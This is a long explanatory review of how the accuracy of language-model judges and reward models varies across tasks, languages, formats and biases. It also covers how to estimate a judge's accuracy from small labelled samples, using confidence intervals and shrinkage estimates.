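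On conciseness, o1's 15% accuracy is worse than guessing. In these pairs, the worse answer averaged 281 tokens (words or parts of words) and the better one 116, so o1 presumably favored the longer answer. The judges had instructions to prefer the shorter answer when the two were otherwise equal, so a wrong verdict was at least a failure to follow the marking scheme. Some people might still agree with o1's choices, because the extra material was often an accurate quotation from the documents.

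Some of the correct verdicts may also have been lucky. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o check whether six judges' explanations for their correct verdicts used the right criterion. Counting only the verdicts that passed this check lowered accuracy by about 20 points on average. That figure depends on GPT-4o's accuracy at this task, which nobody had tested.

### Does the cited source support the claim?

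Attribution, a narrower version of this task, means deciding whether a cited passage supports a sentence in a generated answer. Developers often use small automatic scorers for this because they cost little to run. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) audited eight of these scorers and one prompted judge, Claude Opus 4.8.

The audit measures performance with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the share of all possible pairings of a supported claim with an unsupported one in which the supported claim got the higher score, counting a tie as half. If two supported claims score 0.9 and 0.4 and two unsupported ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the supported claim scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

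AUROC doesn't depend on what share of claims are supported, which makes it easier to compare across datasets than raw accuracy or kappa. It also doesn't measure how harshly a scorer grades. Halving all of a scorer's scores would leave its AUROC unchanged, but a developer who accepts only claims that score above 0.5 would then reject nearly everything.

The main test used 1,610 human-labelled claims from four sources. The table shows three of the automatic scorers. The entailment model was trained on MNLI, a standard dataset, to decide whether one text follows from another. BERTScore measures how similar two texts are, and MiniCheck is a model trained to check claims against documents.

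| Source of the claims | Entailment model | BERTScore | MiniCheck | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short claims) | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Stanford-GenSearch (search engines) | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| ExpertQA (specialist questions) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

The entailment model was the best of the eight automatic scorers on AttributedQA but close to guessing on LFQA. It was also the best scorer on another set of long answers, with an AUROC of 0.80, so answer length alone doesn't seem to explain the poor result on LFQA. Choosing a scorer by its results on other sources also worked badly. When Ding and colleagues picked the scorer with the best average on three of the sources and used it on the fourth, its AUROC was on average 0.17 lower than the best scorer's for that source.

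Claude Opus 4.8 always did much better than chance, so of the evaluators in the table it has the strongest evidence of working everywhere. But it ranked an unsupported claim above a supported one in about 27% of pairings on ExpertQA, compared with about 8% on AttributedQA. It scored only about 100 claims from each source, but by a rough calculation the gap is about three times its standard error. It also cost about 100 times as much to run as the automatic scorers.

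Opus 4.8 returned no usable score for 72 of the 480 claims, and its figures would be too high if those claims were the difficult ones. When Ding and colleagues filled in each missing score with 0.5, the range fell slightly, from 0.73–0.92 to 0.71–0.89.

Part of the variation may come from the human labels. Ding and colleagues had Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 label 160 claims as supported or not. The two models agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.83) but only moderately with the human labels (about 0.47). On ExpertQA, they matched the human labels 58% and 63% of the time. Either the models share a misunderstanding or many of those labels are doubtful.

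### Languages other than English

Most evidence about language-model judges comes from English. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings*, a 2026 review, searched a large archive of language-technology papers and found only 33 in which a model judged work in several languages or in a language with little text available for training.

Of these 33 papers, 23 compared the judge with human or other reference labels in at least one language, two checked only the judge's consistency, and eight did not check it. Some of the 23 checked only the easiest language. For example, one paper built a judge of dialogue in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but compared it with human ratings only in English.

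Researchers have found problems when testing judges in other languages. According to the review, Fu and Liu tested judges in 25 languages in 2025 and found an average Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two sets of ratings) of about 0.3. Judges were particularly inconsistent in languages with little training text, and larger models did not reliably do better. Kappa measures only consistency, but if a judge gives different verdicts on the same answer in two languages, at least one must be wrong.

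Another study in the review found that GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than human raters when the raters disagreed with each other, especially in languages with less available text or a non-Latin script. A judge that is accurate in English may therefore score too high in Bengali, and a developer who relied on its scores could wrongly conclude that a product works equally well in both languages.

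### Reward models by category

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 evaluators, mostly reward models, on 1,865 prompts in six categories. In five categories, the evaluator must give the highest score to the one good answer out of four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The sixth, called ties, uses questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", and has its own scoring rule.

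The table compares the reward model that had the highest average, an older reward model from the same developer, and two general models used as judges.

| Category | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 85% | 70% | 76% | 83% |
| Precise instructions | 66% | 43% | 62% | 42% |
| Mathematics | 78% | 63% | 90% | 75% |
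| Safety | 97% | 93% | 88% | 90% |
| Focus (staying on topic) | 98% | 96% | 81% | 86% |
| Ties | 81% | 74% | 81% | 84% |

All 21 evaluators in the published table did worst on precise instructions, such as "Answer without the letter u". A short program can check that instruction perfectly. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar averages, but Claude Opus 4 was 7 points more accurate on factuality and 20 points less accurate on precise instructions.

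Malik and colleagues report that leading models score at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Some of that drop comes from the format, which requires picking the best of four answers instead of the better of two. An evaluator that gets 90% of pairs right would pick the best of four only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) if its three comparisons were independent. They probably aren't fully independent, so the format would lower its score by somewhat less than 17 points. The rest of the drop presumably reflects harder material.

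The older Skywork model's measured accuracy in mathematics depends on the benchmark. It scored 77% on JudgeBench's mathematics pairs and 63% on RewardBench 2, which are almost the same result (0.54 and 0.50) when rescaled so that guessing is 0 and perfection is 1. But *RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether reward models notice subtle errors despite differences in style, and there the model got only 28% of the hard mathematics pairs right, when guessing would give 50%. In these pairs, the wrong answer has the more attractive style. A developer could therefore get consistent results for mathematics from the first two benchmarks and not learn how the model would perform on the third.

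### Specialist fields

In medicine and similar fields, researchers often have no answer key, so they must compare the judge with specialists. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) did this in dietetics and mental health. Specialists and a language-model judge answered the same questions about a model's output, such as how accurate and clear it was and how well it suited the person asking.

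The judge generally agreed more with the mental health specialists than with the dietitians, including on accuracy. Telling the model to act as an expert, a common way to adapt a judge to a new field, helped slightly overall but not on every question. In mental health, it notably reduced agreement about clarity.

Agreement with specialists is weaker evidence than accuracy on JudgeBench, because low agreement in dietetics could mean either that the judge knows less about diet or that dietitians disagree more among themselves. To tell these apart, a researcher would need several specialists to rate each output, then compare how often the judge agrees with each specialist to how often the specialists agree with each other.

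### Rating one answer or comparing two

Nearly all the figures so far come from judges that compared answers. Jiang and colleagues also had ten judges rate each program separately on a scale from 1 to 5, then counted how often the correct program in a pair got the higher score. About half of the pairs tied.

In the table, "ties split" shows the accuracy a judge would have if a coin toss decided each tie.

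| Judge | Higher score to the correct program | Higher score to the wrong program | Tied | Accuracy with ties split | Accuracy when comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 46% | 7% | 47% | 69% | 77% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39% | 11% | 49% | 64% | 75% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21% | 31% | 47% | 45% | 67% |

Even with ties split, all ten judges were between 3 and 22 points more accurate when comparing two programs than when rating them one at a time, so ties don't account for the whole difference. When rating single programs, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B gave the wrong program a higher score than the correct one more often than the reverse. It would have looked like a reasonable judge in a paired test, despite being useless or worse at rating single programs.

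Single ratings can still be useful when the scores differ. QwQ-32B was right on 86% of the pairs it didn't tie, although those were probably the easier ones. A finer scale might have produced fewer ties.

Comparing has the advantage partly because the researchers made sure that one of the two programs worked, whereas in practice both might fail. Comparison also gets harder with more candidates. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had to prefer a correct program to every incorrect one among five candidates, it succeeded 82% of the time with programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but 42% of the time with programs it wrote itself.

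The advantage of comparing answers over rating them directly may extend beyond code. The multilingual review cites a study of Indian languages in which judges agreed with people less on direct ratings than on comparisons, particularly in Bengali and Odia. On RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues tried both formats with each general model and reported only the better result, so anyone using one of those models in the other format should expect lower accuracy than the published figure.

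### Two judges across several settings

The table below brings together results for two judges. The "rescaled" column sets guessing to 0 and perfection to 1.

| Judge and setting | Accuracy | Guessing | Rescaled | Where the correct verdicts come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | | | | |
| JudgeBench, all subjects | 87% | 25% | 0.82 | Answer keys and code tests |
| CodeJudgeBench, code generation | 82% | 50% | 0.64 | Code tests |
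| CodeJudgeBench, unit tests | 79% | 50% | 0.59 | Known outputs |
| RewardBench 2, mathematics | 90% | 25% | 0.86 | Majority vote, then a manual check |
| RewardBench 2, factuality | 76% | 25% | 0.67 | Two language models that agreed |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 62% | 25% | 0.49 | A program, then a manual check |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | | | | |
| JudgeBench, knowledge | 59% | 25% | 0.45 | Exam answer keys |
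| JudgeBench, coding | 93% | 25% | 0.90 | Code tests |
| Documents, faithful answers to questions | 72% | 25% | 0.63 | Human annotations and deliberate errors |
| Documents, concise answers to questions | 20% | 25% | −0.06 | Human annotations and added quotations |

Rescaling corrects for guessing but not for difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rescaled scores were 0.86 in mathematics on JudgeBench and 0.64 in code generation on CodeJudgeBench. This doesn't show that it judges mathematics better, because CodeJudgeBench used code from strong models and kept only problems on which those models sometimes failed. The scoring rules also differ, and strong position bias lowers a judge's score more on JudgeBench than on CodeJudgeBench.

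Two language models labeled the factuality data, and people only spot-checked the labels, so a judge that makes the same mistakes as those models would score too high, and one that catches their mistakes would score too low. Opus 4.8's attribution results can't go in the table because they are AUROC scores, which measure how well a judge ranks claims, not how many of its verdicts are right.

Rows from the same benchmark are the safest to compare because they share a scoring rule. DeepSeek-R1 was 34 points more accurate on coding than on knowledge within JudgeBench, and 52 points more accurate on faithfulness than on conciseness when judging against documents. A single overall score for either benchmark would hide these differences.

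## Why does a language-model judge's accuracy change with the task?

Knowing the cause of DeepSeek-R1's 34-point gap between coding and knowledge would help predict its results on a new task. A judge may fail because it can't solve the problem itself or because its training suited it to only one rating format. It may also rely on superficial features, such as the length or order of the answers, which are a better guide to quality on some tasks than on others.

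### Can a judge check what it can't solve?

If a judge has to work out the right answer before it can recognise one, its accuracy should depend on how well it can do the task itself. Tan and colleagues tested this by having four models both solve the JudgeBench problems and judge the pairs of answers.

| Model | Mathematics: solving | Mathematics: judging | Coding: solving | Coding: judging | All subjects: solving | All subjects: judging |
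|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59% | 75% | 74% | 60% | 55% | 57% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61% | 66% | 88% | 64% | 65% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 68% | 70% | 67% | 50% | 58% | 57% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38% | 64% | 64% | 26% | 40% | 47% |

(The published table gives Llama 63% for solving mathematics and 68% for reasoning. These seem to be swapped, since 67.86% is exactly 38 of the 56 mathematics problems but isn't a whole number of the 98 reasoning problems.)

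Across all subjects combined, the four models rank in the same order as solvers and as judges, and Tan and colleagues conclude that the two abilities are highly correlated. But how well a model solves problems in each subject doesn't predict which subjects it will judge well. Coding was the best subject for three of the four models as solvers, but for none of them as judges.

A model that can write a working program evidently can't always recognise one by reading it. GPT-4o solved 74% of the coding problems but judged only 60% of the pairs correctly, so it must have misjudged at least 14% of the pairs even though it had solved the problem. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figure is at least 38%.

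*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) examined the link between a judge's ability to answer a question and its accuracy in grading other answers to it. The study used 160 business and finance questions written by professionals and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and human experts marked the answers right or wrong. Five of the models then served as judges, so the researchers knew which questions each judge had answered correctly.

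The table shows the judges' average agreement with the experts (Cohen's kappa), calculated from the published figures for the five judges. In the paired format, the judge had to pick the correct one of two answers.

| Reference answer supplied to the judge | Pairs: judge could answer | Pairs: judge could not | Single answers: judge could answer | Single answers: judge could not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
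| None | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| The judge's own | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Written by a human expert | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, the judges performed poorly on questions they couldn't answer, with a kappa of 0.19. A correct reference raised kappa to 0.74 on the same pairs, so the judges mostly lacked the right answer, not the ability to compare answers with it. Those questions were probably harder in general, which might have made the answers harder for anyone to judge, but that doesn't explain the improvement, since the pairs didn't change.

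On this account, a judge's accuracy can fall on a new task simply because it can answer fewer of the questions. Suppose that in both history and economics, a judge is right 90% of the time on questions it can answer and 55% of the time on the rest. If it can answer 80% of the history questions but only 40% of the economics questions, its accuracy will be 83% in history and 69% in economics.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) gives weaker evidence of the same pattern. Models averaged below 40% for substantive accuracy on a Polish legal exam, and a model's grades for the answers differed substantially from those of human judges. These results fit the idea that a judge needs to be able to solve the problem it grades, but they don't show that the model graded badly on the questions it would have failed.

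### What a reference answer can fix

Giving the judge a reference answer is an old remedy. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which introduced MT-Bench, includes a prompt that tells the judge to begin by comparing the answer with a reference. But the references can be wrong. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 GPT-4-written references that came with their MT-Bench questions and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

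A wrong reference answer can be worse than none. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' overall kappa was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with one that a person had edited to be wrong. It was 0.69 with an expert's reference and 0.61 with one that GPT-4o wrote and a person verified. Someone with a limited budget could therefore have people verify a model's references instead of writing their own.

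Reference answers work best when only one answer is acceptable. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested a judge on 500 pairs. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on correct and on incorrect answers, was 0.92 with a reference answer, 0.85 with relevant background knowledge instead, and 0.65 with neither. The reference helped partly because correct answers simply repeated it. For summaries, where many different texts are acceptable, the reference led the judge to flag correct sentences as errors more often, although the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods.

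Incomplete references cause a similar problem. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges given only reference answers made 71 errors on 624 answers, and in 66 of those cases they were too strict. Human annotators had found 26 answers factually correct that had been labeled wrong based on the references. Judges with only the references gave these answers average scores of about 0.3, while judges with retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78. So although a match with the reference is good evidence that an answer is right, a mismatch is much weaker evidence of an error.

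### When checking is easier than solving

Some problems are much easier to check than to solve. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Finding one can take a very long search, but checking a proposed route only requires following it. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) trained reward models based on a small language model to check such routes, and these models got at least 98% right on new cases. The paper shows that this kind of model can learn to verify solutions without learning to generate them.

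A judge could therefore be accurate on a task it can't do, provided there is a checking procedure that it can follow. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied this with 37 models and nine sets of problems, including Sudoku, mathematics and factual questions. They measured how much a judge helps when a model keeps producing answers until the judge accepts one:

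gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 problems right, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. The judge then accepts 54 correct answers and 12 wrong ones, so 82% of the accepted answers are correct, compared with 60% of all the answers, a gain of 22 points.

Gains were consistently higher on mathematical and logical tasks. Better solvers were generally more accurate judges, but they were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or related models. A model that makes a mistake when solving a problem may well repeat it when checking the answer. A judge tested on answers from other developers' models may therefore be less accurate when judging its own.

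For factual questions, there may be no procedure for checking an answer, since a judge without access to documents either has learned the fact or hasn't. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites an earlier study in which Qwen-2 models were no better at checking answers to a set of factual questions than at answering the questions themselves. The paper disputes that this result extends to facts in general, and also cites cases where models seem better at producing work than at checking it.

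*Hard2Verify* (2025) seems to strongly support the view that checking a solution is easier than writing one. Mathematical experts marked each of 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to very hard problems, and three models then checked their own solutions. On most problems, a model judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly.

That comparison makes the judge look much better than it is. A judge that approves every step agrees with the experts only on the steps that are right, so its score for checking equals its score for solving. Any judge that flags a few more wrong steps than right ones will score higher. The published scores imply the following for three judges tested on all the solutions.

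| Judge | Correct steps approved | Faulty steps caught |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 10% |

*Hard2Verify* reports that the weaker judges failed by approving nearly everything, and that the ranking of judges roughly followed their ability to solve very hard mathematics problems. It suggests that checking may require some baseline solving ability, which seems the best reading of the evidence so far. A judge needs to understand each step well enough to notice when one is wrong, even if it can't produce a whole solution itself.

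### Judges that learn the format

A developer can also train a model to judge, usually on thousands of examples rated by people or a stronger model. Huang, Qu and colleagues tested four such judges on each other's test sets in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024). The models are now outdated, but the experiment clearly shows how a judge's accuracy can depend on the task. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained to compare pairs of answers, Prometheus to rate single answers, and Auto-J to do both.

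| Judge | JudgeLM's pairs | PandaLM's pairs | Prometheus's single ratings (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82% | 68% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66% | 69% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J-13B | 78% | 72% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus-13B | 25% | 29% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 (not trained to judge) | 84% | 76% | 0.74 |

Prometheus was the best judge of single answers and by far the worst judge of pairs. Some of this was a failure to handle the unfamiliar request. When it rated the two answers separately and the researchers compared the ratings, its accuracy rose to 54% and 45%, which was still well below the others. (GPT-4's own ratings served as the correct ones for JudgeLM's and Prometheus's test sets, so its scores there are probably flattering.)

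JudgeLM did almost as well as PandaLM on PandaLM's own pairs, so moving to another developer's data put it at little disadvantage. Switching from comparing pairs to rating single responses hurt its performance much more. If training has made a judge dependent on a format, its accuracy should carry over better to new material in that format than to familiar material in a new format.

Changing the instructions also had little effect on the trained judges, so giving them a marking scheme for a new task may not help much. When Huang and colleagues prompted Auto-J and Prometheus to judge one quality, such as factual accuracy, the judges performed about as well as with the original general prompt.

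Newer trained judges are more accurate, but not in every subject. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter judge scored 53% on JudgeBench, compared with 41% for the Llama model it was built from. Its mathematics score rose from 45% to 73%, while its coding score stayed at 33%. The 70-billion-parameter version improved in every subject except coding, where its score fell from 52% to 48%. There were only 42 coding pairs, so that drop could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the training helped with code.

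On *Hard2Verify*'s harder mathematics, even reward models trained to score each step of a solution did badly. The best of them, UniversalPRM-7B, had a balanced accuracy of 64% on individual steps, compared with 83% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model with no special training as a judge.

Format also affects general reasoning models. In *Hard2Verify*, Gemini 2.5 Pro's balanced accuracy was 52% when it was asked to name the first faulty step in a solution, but 66% when it marked every step and the first one it rejected was taken as its answer. Raising reasoning effort from low to high also substantially improved the performance of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B, but taking a majority vote over as many as 16 low-effort attempts made almost no difference. Voting removes random errors, so most of this judge's errors were probably systematic.

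The answers a trained judge evaluates will also change as new models come out. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues argue that standard tests ignore this. They examine whether trained judges work for answers from newer and older models, and for questions that weren't in the training data.

### Superficial features that mislead on some tasks

A judge that always picks the longer answer will be accurate only on tasks where the longer answer is usually better.

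A language-model judge can be less accurate when the wrong answer looks better, for example because it is more fluent or longer. Huang and colleagues tested four trained judges on LLMBar, and they got 53% to 70% of its ordinary pairs of answers right. On four sets where the wrong answer looked better, they got between 17% and 47% right, and guessing would give 50%. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 94% on the ordinary pairs to between 64% and 77% on those sets.

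Stronger judges are less easily misled. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* added harmless padding to answers and measured how much this affected the verdicts. The measured bias was 0.55 for the small Qwen3 1.7B and about 0.13 for MiniMax models.

Position bias also depends on the task, as mentioned earlier for the four small judges in *Will the Judge Flip?*, an October 2026 study. Swapping the order of the two answers changed the judges' verdicts on 19 to 47 of 100 pairs, while rerunning the same pairs in the original order changed none, so the flips weren't random variation.

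Flips matter because the judges were not much better than guessing on the pairs where they occurred. On JudgeBench, the judges' verdicts in the original order were right on 60–69% of the pairs that didn't flip and 47–51% of those that did. As a rough example, if a judge is right on 65% of the pairs that don't flip and 50% of those that do, an increase in its flip rate from 20% to 40% lowers its accuracy in a single order only from 62% to 59%, but lowers its score for being right in both orders from 52% to 39%.

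### Predicting flips from inside the judge

*Will the Judge Flip?* also tried to predict flips without running the second order, using a linear probe. As a language model reads and writes, it represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, which each of its layers updates. A probe is a small, separate formula that tries to read one piece of information from that list. Here the formula was

P(flip) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

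where h is the list of numbers just before the judge gives its verdict, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. To find w and b, the researchers used 534 JudgeBench pairs for which they already knew whether each judge flipped. They then froze the probe and applied it to 1,802 MT-Bench comparisons. AUROC here measures how well the probe ranks pairs that flip above pairs that don't.

| Judge | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | AUROC, JudgeBench | AUROC, MT-Bench |
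|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50% | 38% | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-4B | 32% | 17% | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37% | 17% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 19% | 0.62 | 0.73 |

(The JudgeBench AUROCs come from pairs held out of the probe's training.)

All four judges flipped less often on MT-Bench, but the probe was still about as good as before, or better, at distinguishing the pairs that flipped. On JudgeBench, it also outperformed a combination of simpler signs, including the judge's stated confidence and the difference in length between the answers.

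The size of a bias can change like this even if its cause stays the same. If a judge scored each answer and added one point to whichever came first, swapping the answers would flip its verdict whenever their scores before the bonus were less than a point apart. If those gaps were spread evenly between 0 and 2 points on one benchmark, half of the verdicts would flip. If they were spread evenly between 0 and 5 points on another, only a fifth would. If the judge's internal numbers reflect how close the decision is, a probe that learned to read this on the first benchmark would also work on the second.

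JudgeBench probably has more close decisions, since the same model wrote both answers in each pair, but the study didn't test this explanation. It shows that the judge's internal numbers contain information about flips, but it doesn't show that the judge uses this information or that the probe is detecting close decisions.

The probe's ranking of pairs carried over better than its probabilities did. The study reports that the probe's Brier scores on MT-Bench were better than those from always predicting the JudgeBench flip rate. Against the stricter baseline of always predicting MT-Bench's own flip rate, the probe scores clearly better for Qwen3-8B (0.110 against 0.143), but by less than 0.01 for the other three judges. A user could therefore use the probe to choose which comparisons to run in both orders, but would need to check its stated chance of a flip on a new task before relying on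 it. The judges were also small and ran without extended reasoning, and a probe needs internal access that developers don't usually give outsiders.

### How to tell the explanations apart

The most direct way to test whether a judge errs because it can't solve the questions itself is to give it a correct reference answer without changing the answers being judged. If inability is the cause, accuracy should rise most on the questions the judge can't answer. Krumdick and colleagues found that it did. When judges compared pairs of answers, the expert reference raised kappa by 0.55 on those questions and by 0.22 on the others.

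A researcher can test whether a trained judge depends on a rating format by keeping the questions and answers the same and changing only the type of rating. Untrained judges also lose accuracy when they rate programs one at a time instead of comparing them, so the researcher needs to run the same test on the model the judge was built from. Only a larger loss of accuracy in the trained judge would suggest that the training contributed.

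Superficial features are the easiest to test, because a researcher can swap the order of the answers, add padding or rename a program's variables without changing which answer is correct. The judge's ability to solve the task does not by itself explain why its verdict would change after such an edit.

A judge's agreement with human graders can also vary with who wrote the answers. In *BenGER* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini graded solutions to problems in German law. Its ratings of whether the result was correct correlated with human ratings at 0.76 for solutions written by people, but only 0.62 for those written by language models. Poor legal knowledge doesn't easily explain this drop, because it should affect both. Polished writing in the models' solutions might explain it, although a narrower range of quality among them would also lower the correlation.

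The explanations can also work together. A judge that can't tell which answer is right still has to choose one, and may then choose by length or position. If so, flips should be concentrated on questions the judge can't answer, and should be rarer when it is given a correct reference answer. Researchers could check both predictions with the methods Krumdick and colleagues already used.

Sometimes a judge is capable of the task but does poorly because the prompt asks the wrong question. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) had three judges rate explanations of why a system had denied someone's request. The aim was to identify explanations naming facts that, if the person changed them, would get the request allowed. GPT-6 Luna's ratings of whether the reasons were correct barely separated these explanations from the rest (AUROC 0.62), and they didn't predict well whether the explanations were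 faithful either. When the same prompt asked whether changing those facts would work, the AUROC was 0.97. Better wording can't always make up for a weaker judge, though. For Qwen3.8-27B, the more direct question raised the AUROC only from 0.56 to 0.67.

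## How many known answers from the new task are needed?

The most direct way to learn how accurate an evaluator is on a new task is to test it on a random sample of the new work for which someone has established the correct ratings. This requires no theory about why accuracy changes between tasks, but it can be expensive. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) mentions a set of 510 labelled contracts estimated to cost about $2 million.

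### The margin of error in a small test

If an evaluator is right on a share p of n cases, the standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

If an evaluator gets 80 out of 100 cases right, the standard error of its measured accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so the margin of error is about 8 points. Halving that margin takes four times as many cases.

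| Known answers | Right | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% |
| 25 | 20 | 61% to 91% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 400 | 320 | 76% to 84% |
| 1,600 | 1,280 | 78% to 82% |

The table uses Wilson intervals, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for small tests. If an evaluator gets 20 out of 20 right, the simple formula gives a margin of error of zero, even though 20 cases can't establish perfect accuracy. The Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations with 100 cases, the simple formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

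Both formulas assume that the cases are independent. Suppose the 100 cases are ten answers to each of ten essay questions, and the evaluator's results on two answers to the same question correlate at 0.2. The sample then contains about as much information as 36 independent cases, since 100 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 36. Labeling ten answers to each of ten questions is therefore a weaker test than labeling one answer to each of 100, but it takes less of the expert's time because there are fewer questions to think through.

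### Telling 80% from 85%

Small tests are good at detecting evaluators that fail badly. If an evaluator is right 80% of the time, testing it on about 20 cases gives an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference from guessing between two options, which is the usual standard for planning a study.

Smaller differences take far more cases to detect. A user needs about 470 cases to show that an evaluator with a true accuracy of 85% is better than a required 80%. Detecting the difference between two evaluators with true accuracies of 80% and 85% takes about 900 cases each if they mark different work. If they mark the same work and make many of the same errors, so that exactly one of them is right on only 15% of cases, about 470 cases are enough.

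If each evaluator were tested on a separate set of 100 cases, the difference between their scores would be statistically significant only about 15% of the time, but the better evaluator would still score higher about 80% of the time. So 100 cases can help someone choose between the two, but they usually aren't enough to prove that an evaluator meets a standard.

### Combining old results with new ones

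A user with only 25 local cases may also have the evaluator's results from other tasks. Survey statisticians have long faced a similar problem in counties where they interviewed only a few people. According to *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation* (2012), early methods moved each county's average towards the state average, and later methods moved it towards a prediction based on other information about the county.

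The same method works for an evaluator. Call its score on the local cases L and the score predicted from other tasks P. The combined estimate is

wL + (1 − w)P

where w is the weight on the local score. L is off by some amount because of luck in which cases came up, with variance S, which is p(1 − p)/n. P is off because accuracy really does differ between tasks, with variance B. (B includes both how hard the new task is for everyone and the evaluator's own strengths on it.) If the two errors are independent, the expected squared error of the combined estimate is

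w²S + (1 − w)²B

This is smallest when

w = B / (B + S)

So the local score counts for more when tasks differ a lot or the local sample is large.

Suppose an evaluator has averaged 90% on many other tasks and gets 20 of 25 local cases (80%) right. The standard error of the local score is 8 points, so S is 64 squared points. The answer depends on how much the evaluator's accuracy usually varies between tasks.

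| Standard deviation between tasks | Weight on the local score | Combined estimate | Standard error | Local cases the old record is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 12% | 89% | 2.8 points | 178 |
| 15 points | 78% | 82% | 7.1 points | 7 |

The last column gives p(1 − p)/B, the number of cases from the new task that would be as informative as the old record. If the evaluator's accuracy hardly varies across tasks, the old record is far more informative than the 25 new cases. If it varies by 15 points, the old record is about as informative as seven new cases.

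Both situations occur among real judges. In Tan and colleagues' JudgeBench results, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four subjects was about 14 points for DeepSeek-R1 and about 2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But four subjects are too few to estimate a standard deviation well. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1's starts at about 8 points, and its upper limit is too high to be useful. A user with results from only a few old tasks should therefore give the local score more weight than the formula suggests.

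Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, tested this kind of weighted average on four small language models and about a dozen sets of questions. They measured how accurately the models answered questions on each topic rather than how well the models judged answers, but the statistical problem is the same. On the multiple-choice sets, the weighted average's squared error was about 30% lower than that of the local score alone and about 20% lower than that of the prediction alone. The 30% reduction is a modest gain, since it makes the typical error only about 16% smaller. On one set of text-generation tasks, the local score alone was slightly better.

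The prediction came from a fairly elaborate model that used the text of the questions and the language models' confidence. But its predictions for each language model were similar across topics, so much of its benefit presumably came from estimating that language model's average performance. A user without it could probably do nearly as well with the plain average over old tasks.

The weighted average can be far off if the new task is unlike any of the old ones. Suppose the evaluator in the first row of the table had got only 15 of the 25 local cases right. The formula would still give about 87%. But the 30-point gap between the predicted and local scores is about three times what the two sources of error would normally produce. This suggests that the old tasks are a poor guide to the new one and that the user needs more local cases.

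### When the labels could do the judge's job

Sometimes the user only wants to know what share of the new answers is correct, and the evaluator is just a way to avoid checking them by hand. The evaluator's own count will be wrong, but a user who knows its error rates can correct it:

share correct = (share accepted − f) / (s − f)

Here s is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and f is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If s is 95%, f is 40% and the judge accepts 84% of all answers, the share of answers that are actually correct is (84 − 40) / (95 − 40), or 80%.

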